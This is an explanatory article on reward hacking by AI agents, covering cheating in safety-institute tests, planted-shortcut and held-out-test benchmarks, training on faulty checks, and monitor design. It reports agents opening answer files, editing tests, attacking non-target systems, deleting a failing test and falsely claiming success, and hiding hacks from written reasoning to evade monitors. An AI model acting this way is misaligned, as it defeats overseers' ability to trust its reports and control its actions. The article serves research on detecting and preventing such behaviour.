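AISI then looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where an agent must find a hidden string by attacking a simulated system within set limits. Every model it analyzed attempted to cheat in some runs. The agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI analyzed five models and that the rate of attempted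 cheating for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%.

One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration error. The agent kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own infrastructure. This triggered a security alert but did no damage.

Some later models appear to do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In December, Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

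### What hacked runs do to a capability estimate

METR summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs where cheating was detected.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
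| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates can be so far apart because they depend on how cheating runs are counted. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It cheats on five, solves three honestly and fails the other two. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 60% if they are left out, and 80% if they count as successes. The time horizon is below 20 hours by the first count and above 20 hours by the other two.

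Counting every hack as a failure, METR's standard method, assumes that the agent could not have solved any of those tasks honestly. If it could have solved two of the five, its true success rate would be 50%. Leaving the hacked runs out assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which overstates its success rate if it cheats mainly on hard tasks. Leaving them out also removed all of METR's data for several long tasks. Counting hacks as successes measures the agent's ability to get past the scorer. Even the 30% could be too high, because undetected hacks count as honest successes.

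METR considered none of its three figures a robust measure of Sol's ability. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond existing models.

The coding company Cursor found a smaller distortion when it reran agents under stricter conditions, with Claude Opus 4.8's score on one benchmark falling from 91.2% to 82.0%. Rogero reports that an auditing model classified 63% of the same agent's successes on SWE-bench Pro as having retrieved a known fix. Rerunning tasks with the shortcut closed gives a more direct estimate of how far a score is inflated. The share of hacked successes doesn't measure this, because an agent may copy an answer that it could have worked out.

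### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can avoid much of the work of judging runs by planting a shortcut and recording whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method in text-based games, where an agent might find a bug in the rules or a file containing the solution. Across 12 models and four kinds of shortcut, the average hacking rate was 17.2%.

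Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 command-line tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They put a folder containing the reference solution and the grading tests within the agent's reach, as if someone had left it there by accident. Software logged every access to those files. Five agents attempted the tasks under five sets of instructions, and the table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened or altered a planted file.

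| Added instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any vulnerability that allows an unintended solution | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid exploiting an information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Do not open solution or test files | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
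| Do not read this folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

The second row is the most realistic, because an operator can forbid shortcuts in general but seldom knows which ones exist. A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the agents. Gemini's rate rose, but each cell has fewer than 90 runs, so the rise could be due to chance.

The first row is harder to interpret. According to a note in the folder, it held reference solutions and tests for validating the tasks, but the printed text did not forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without it. This run is logged as a hack, but an operator might reasonably call it a misunderstanding that the agent had disclosed. In a run with the strictest instruction, GLM-5.2 reasoned that it might still be allowed to run the files in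 the folder, because the rule only forbade reading them.

How often an agent takes one kind of shortcut does little to predict how often it takes another. Roth and colleagues ran four of the agents on two older benchmarks, and the agents hacked 78–100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench but at most 2% of those in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench.

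### Visible tests and held-out tests

Researchers can also measure hacking with hidden tests, often called held-out tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them as a real user would. The description of each task requires the combinations, so a program that meets it should pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

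Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but results on the held-out tests varied widely. The largest gap between visible and held-out scores was 21 points for tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those with more than 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

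In the clearest hack, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. It wrote a program that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests and looked them up. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search software ranked candidates by their score on the visible tests, so it selected the lookup program over the real compiler.

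Despite its name, the gap that Zhao and colleagues measured mostly reflects ordinary false accepts, since they found that deliberate exploits were rare overall. On a database task, for example, an agent wrote separate code for each type of query. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones because the pieces did not work together, and Zhao and colleagues write that it was not deliberately hacking. The gap may have been larger for weaker models because they failed to build a working whole. Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, found that more capable models generally cheated more, perhaps because they are better at finding a way around an impossible test.

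Making the visible tests more thorough had mixed results. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9 when the agent could see tests of combined features, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points.

### Do weak oracles invite hacking?

The case that they do rests on three premises:

1. The check accepts some work that does not meet the goal.
2. The agent can find out what such work looks like.
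3. Producing it is easier than doing the task.

Any finite test suite for a large program meets the first condition. A sound proof checker does not, as long as the agent can't alter the checker or the statement it has to prove. An agent that can edit its check can make even a good one worthless. On ImpossibleBench, Claude models cheated mostly by changing the tests. Making the tests read-only stopped that method but left other ways to cheat.

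Whether an agent can find the difference between passing the check and doing the task depends on what it can see. Hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench cut successful cheating almost to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. METR suggested that o3 hacked RE-Bench so much more often because it could read the whole scoring function there, though those tasks may also have been harder. Agents can also learn shortcuts from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

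In the games with planted shortcuts, most models hacked more as the puzzles got harder, but on ImpossibleBench they cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. Both results can fit the premise, which compares the effort of doing the task with the effort of taking the shortcut. In the games, only the task got harder, because opening a solution file takes the same effort whether the puzzle is easy or hard. Getting past a contradictory test in a large program may require the agent to understand much of the code first, so the shortcut becomes harder along with the task.

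Even if all three premises hold, an agent won't hack unless passing the check influences its actions more than the goal behind the check does. METR paid people to get high scores on the same kinds of task and knew of only one who had cheated the way the models did, though people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late. AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thought the details of training mattered more.

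### When there is no check to hack

If an open-ended task has no check, someone still has to decide whether to accept the work, often by reading the agent's report. The agent can then get its work accepted by overstating what it did. METR similarly says that an agent rewarded by a judge during training may learn to convince the judge.

Agents do overclaim in ordinary use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent failed to convert a test to a new format, deleted it, and reported that the conversion was complete. The agent removed a failure from the check by deleting the test and then misled the user about the result, so hacking and overclaiming can occur together.

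It is less clear that false claims replace hacks when a check is removed. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, they counted how many altered tests the agents passed but not whether the agents' claims became less accurate. To show that one failure replaces the other, researchers would have to give the same agents the same tasks with and without a check and compare how often each failure occurs. An operator who removes a weak check may get fewer hacks simply because there is less to hack, and would also lose a way of catching false claims.

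### Why a detected rate is a lower bound

Every detection method misses some hacks. Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench records only the shortcuts planted in it, so an agent that exploited another weakness would count as honest. AISI searched its records with a language model and warns that the search may have missed some attempts. On ImpossibleBench, where every pass was a known cheat, language-model monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats on short problems but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. If a monitor catches half of all hacks and raises no false alarms, a reported rate of 10% means a true rate of 20%.

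METR compared two methods of finding reward hacks on one set of runs by an older Claude model. Inspecting unusually high scores revealed three hacks, and a model reading the transcripts found four, including two of the same ones. If the methods miss hacks independently, the usual estimate of the total is 3 × 4 / 2, or six, one more than the five they found together. The numbers are tiny, and a subtle hack would probably escape both methods, so six may be too low.

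A raw count of flagged runs is not a lower bound on reward hacking, because some of the flags are false. METR's two detection methods had very high false positive rates, so people reviewed the flagged runs before METR counted them. The bound also applies only to the runs examined. Agents may hack less often in everyday work than on impossible tasks or when they can open a folder of answers.

In AISI's tests, models did not reliably admit to attempted cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not discuss the cheating either. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

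The rate can therefore fall because agents hack less or because they hide it better. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behavior. METR added that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer signs of misconduct, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A score such as GPT-6 Astra's 0% is stronger evidence of improvement if investigators also search for hacks the test was not built to record.

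## Training agents on checks that make mistakes

When a developer trains an agent on a weak check, the check's mistakes change how the agent behaves, which doesn't happen when an operator only uses the check to grade the agent's work. In reinforcement learning from an automatic check, the agent makes several attempts at each task, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average. The agent learns nothing from a group in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails.

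### Random and repeatable errors

A false reject withholds reward from good work, but the model can still learn the same method from other attempts that pass. A false accept rewards a wrong method, and if the check accepts that method every time, training reinforces it as strongly as the right one.

Suppose a model is learning to write the leap-year function. In this invented example, 20% of its attempts are correct at first, 8% check only for divisibility by 4, and 72% are wrong in other ways. Suppose also that training increases a method's share of attempts at a rate that depends only on how far its average reward exceeds the overall average.

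| The check's error | Average reward for correct work | Average reward for "divisible by 4" | Where training leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a random 10% of wrong attempts | 1 | 0.1 | 100% correct |
| Always accepts "divisible by 4" | 1 | 1 | 71% correct, 29% "divisible by 4" |
| Rejects a random 10% of correct attempts | 0.9 | 0 | 100% correct, but more slowly |
| Always rejects one style of correct code | 1, or 0 for that style | 0 | 100% correct, but that style disappears |

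At the start, the first two checks each accept 8 of every 80 wrong attempts. Random errors average out, so the correct method still earns far more reward than any wrong one. With the repeatable error, the accepted wrong method earns the same reward as the correct one, so the two keep their original ratio of 20 correct to 8 wrong. Repeatable false rejects do the most harm when the check rejects every correct method the model can find, because the model is then never rewarded for a correct attempt.

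*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites two experiments on training with faulty checks. Plesner and colleagues found that random errors in up to 15% of verdicts did little harm to training. Egashira and colleagues planted errors in the checks on arithmetic tasks. Training stalled or collapsed when the checks consistently accepted certain wrong answers, but not when they accepted wrong answers at random.

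### Training on leaky tests

In July 2026 Zhang published an experiment on false accepts that already existed in a public test suite. Zhang preregistered the design and the main criteria. One group of models earned reward by passing the original tests of MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems with about three tests per task. The other group had to pass a separate set of about 105 tests per task, which a later project had generated for the same problems. Both groups started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps. Zhang ran each version five times.

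Zhang then graded both groups on 292 new tasks, using the larger kind of test set. The models trained on the larger sets scored 0.20 percentage points higher, with an upper 95% confidence bound of 0.75 points. Zhang had decided in advance that a bound below 1.5 points would mean no meaningful loss from training on the original tests. Repeating the experiment with two other small models led to the same conclusion. The original tests did inflate the training score, which was 8.37 points higher than with the larger sets.

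The null result is less reassuring given how little the models gained from training. Pass rates rose by about 2 points overall, with gains of less than 3 points on new MBPP tasks and less than 2 on the rest. The data can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be more than a third of the overall gain. However, the comparison favored the larger test sets, because they supplied both the reward and the final grade.

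An audit before training, which took little compute, showed which tasks were most likely to produce false accepts. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and flagged the 77 of 250 tasks where at least one program passed the original tests but failed the larger set. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on the flagged tasks failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the others.

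The larger, "repaired" test set was also a weak oracle, because a program could fail it without being wrong. Zhang audited all 2,821 of the first model's failures on this set and found wrong code in only 48% of them (95% interval 36–61%). The other failures had causes such as tests that rejected acceptable code, invalid inputs and time limits.

The false accepts may have done little harm because training did not make them much more common. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, and Zhang found no sign of deliberate hacking. Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the models already made rather than teaching them new ones. This nearly constant share resembles the second row of the table, where the ratio of the accepted mistake to the correct method stays the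 same.

The average may still hide some harm. On 47 new tasks whose original tests were leaky, the models trained on the larger sets finished 1.60 points ahead, compared with 0.03 points on 81 tasks where the audit found no leak. Zhang noticed this only after seeing the data. Five tasks accounted for 60% of the difference, and it did not clearly appear in the other two models. The experiment also covered only small models, short problems and brief training.

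### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, published in September, worked out mathematically when training on a fixed, imperfect check reduces correctness. Let *p* be the share of attempts that the check accepts and *q* the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. The share of all attempts that are correct is then *p*(1 − *q*), if the check never rejects good work, as they assume. Training raises *p*, and correctness falls whenever

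*p* × (rate of increase in *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (rate of increase in *p*).

For example, if *p* rises from 50% to 60% while *q* rises from 10% to 30%, the average reward goes up by 10 points, but the share of correct work falls from 45% to 42%. In Zhang's experiment, *q* hardly changed, so higher reward could still bring more correct work.

Two effects determine whether *q* grows. First, accepted errors contribute to each training update in proportion to how common they are, so a frequent error reinforces itself. Second, an update meant to favor correct work over rejected work can help accepted errors even more than it helps correct work. For instance, an agent that learns to read the tests before coding may write more correct programs, but it may also find it much easier to write programs that just store the expected answers. The second effect can also work against accepted errors, and if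 it is strong enough, *q* falls.

Moya and colleagues also proved that a developer can't detect wrong programs that the check accepted from its verdicts alone. Suppose the check gives the same verdicts in two worlds, but every accepted program is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training then produces the same programs, rewards and updates in both, so a monitor that has only this record must raise the alarm equally often in each. Knowing that some accepted programs are wrong doesn't help identify them, and a correction that suppresses them in one possible world would suppress correct programs in another.

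This is a worst-case result. A reviewer who understands the task has information that the record lacks and may well spot a wrong program. Moya and colleagues propose getting such information from audits, which reveal whether selected accepted answers are correct, and using the results to adjust the training updates. In their test with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell until they added this correction, which reversed the trend. The correction works only if it is stronger than the reward's pressure towards errors.

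### A penalty on the model's own account

A check can get extra information from the reasoning an agent writes before it acts. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reported that a model given this reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), detected reward hacking much better than one given only the agent's actions and outputs.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small run at Google, not part of any production model, that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solutions with features associated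 with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A developer who counted the hacking terms would have concluded that the penalty was working. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. A monitor that relied on open mentions could have caught at most 89% of hacks at the start and 64% at the end. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

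An agent's own account is therefore most useful as a check when training does not reward or punish the account's contents. If training penalizes a model for writing about shortcuts, the model can score better either by taking fewer of them or by mentioning them less. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Penalizing only a model's final output may still affect its reasoning. In toy experiments described in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalized models only for mentioning a form of cheating in their final output, but the mentions disappeared from the reasoning too. Developers can also expose the reasoning to the training signal by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened in around 8% of training episodes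 for Claude Mythos Preview, and that it was at least the second such incident at Anthropic.

### Hardening a check against stronger agents

Developers can also repair the check itself. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for checks that needed repair by asking three frontier models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks. The models found a way to cheat on 409 of them (22%).

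Their repair method, published in October, first moves the check to a separate environment that the agent can't edit and copies over only the files needed for grading. One model then looks for ways to pass without doing the task, and another changes the check to block whatever the first one finds. The attacking model can read the check's code, which partly makes up for it being weaker than the agents the check will later be used on. Before accepting a change, the system reviews it, confirms that known good solutions still pass, and has a model solve the task from scratch. The search then starts again on the repaired check.

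GPT-5.6 Luna hardened 102 Terminal Bench tasks in this way, and three stronger models then attacked them. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded before and after hardening.

| Agent | Honest solutions | Attacks without the check's code | Attacks with the check's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% → 92.5% | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% → 91.2% | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% |
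| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% → 79.1% | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% |

The attackers had instructions to cheat, so these rates don't measure how often agents hack spontaneously. They show that a weaker model can fix many of the loopholes a stronger one would exploit. But an attacker that could read the hardened check still succeeded in 40–63% of attempts.

A task to fix the astronomy software Astropy shows why one round of repairs to a check isn't enough. After the check moved to its own environment, the system still copied over the agent's whole working folder, so an agent could replace the real tests by putting its own in that folder. The repair loop then restricted the copy to the one file that the agent was supposed to change.

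Stricter checks can also reject legitimate solutions. Zeng and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to compare versions of a single round of repair based on up to 15 successful attacks. The honest success rate fell from 93.1% to 83.0% when the repair had no safeguards for legitimate solutions. Adding the safeguards kept the rate at 93.8%, but attacks by an agent that could read the check then succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 72.5% without the safeguards. The full repair loop reduced the success rate of those attacks to 63.1% and lowered honest success by about 2 points.

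The loss may not be as small on other tasks. Zeng and colleagues chose tasks that Luna could solve and for which they had verified solutions to test against. Even with those solutions, a repair could block a valid approach that nobody had tried, and the tests wouldn't reveal it. If a task has no known solution, repairs can't be tested this way.

### Rebuilding the check as the agent improves

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so developers have to keep rebuilding the check. In one experiment, the Qwen team trained a model to build web pages, with a judge that read the code and looked at screenshots. The model learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. A judge that used the pages in a browser, clicking buttons and filling in forms, avoided this problem and led to better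 pages.

For bug-fixing tasks, the team first removed known sources of leaked answers, such as later versions of the code in a project's history. After that, tampering with tests no longer helped agents, but looking for the published solution still did. Runs that retrieved solution material passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% of all runs. The team therefore added a monitor that reads the full record of each run, including commands, network access and opened files, and reduces the reward for suspicious behavior. An AI reviewer regularly examines new runs for shortcuts and adds recurring ones to the monitor's list.

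The table gives average results on three versions of SWE-bench after training with and without the monitor. A clean pass is one that the monitor did not flag.

| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean passes | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Flagged passes | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by about 8 points while the clean rate rose by 20, so a developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the worse model. Without the monitor, clean performance dropped sharply late in training. Zhang saw no such drop, perhaps because Zhang's models could only write a short function, while the Qwen agents could search for a published fix.

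However, the same monitor shaped the training and determined which passes counted as clean. A model that learned a shortcut missing from the monitor's list would earn full reward and count as clean. The monitor tracks actions, which are probably harder to disguise than written reasoning, but a separate audit still needs to confirm the 20-point gain. The monitor may also penalize honest runs that look suspicious, and the clean pass rate would count those as failures.

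The Qwen team also addressed false rejects, using an AI judge to look for tasks with unclear instructions or with tests that did not match the instructions. Such faults were much more common in tasks that a model never solved, so some apparent failures probably came from the tests. Removing the faulty tasks before training improved results on two versions of SWE-bench and left them about the same on the third.

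Both repair methods can block an exploit only after a person or model has found it. The Qwen monitor learns a new pattern only after agents have started using it, and by then training may already have rewarded it many times. Zeng and colleagues search for exploits in advance, but their loop can stop when a weaker model finds no more, even though a stronger model might. Rebuilding the check repeatedly can shorten the time an exploit stays open, but it can't show that none remain.

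Auditing a random sample of accepted work can reveal errors that don't match any known exploit, but only if someone can reliably judge each item.
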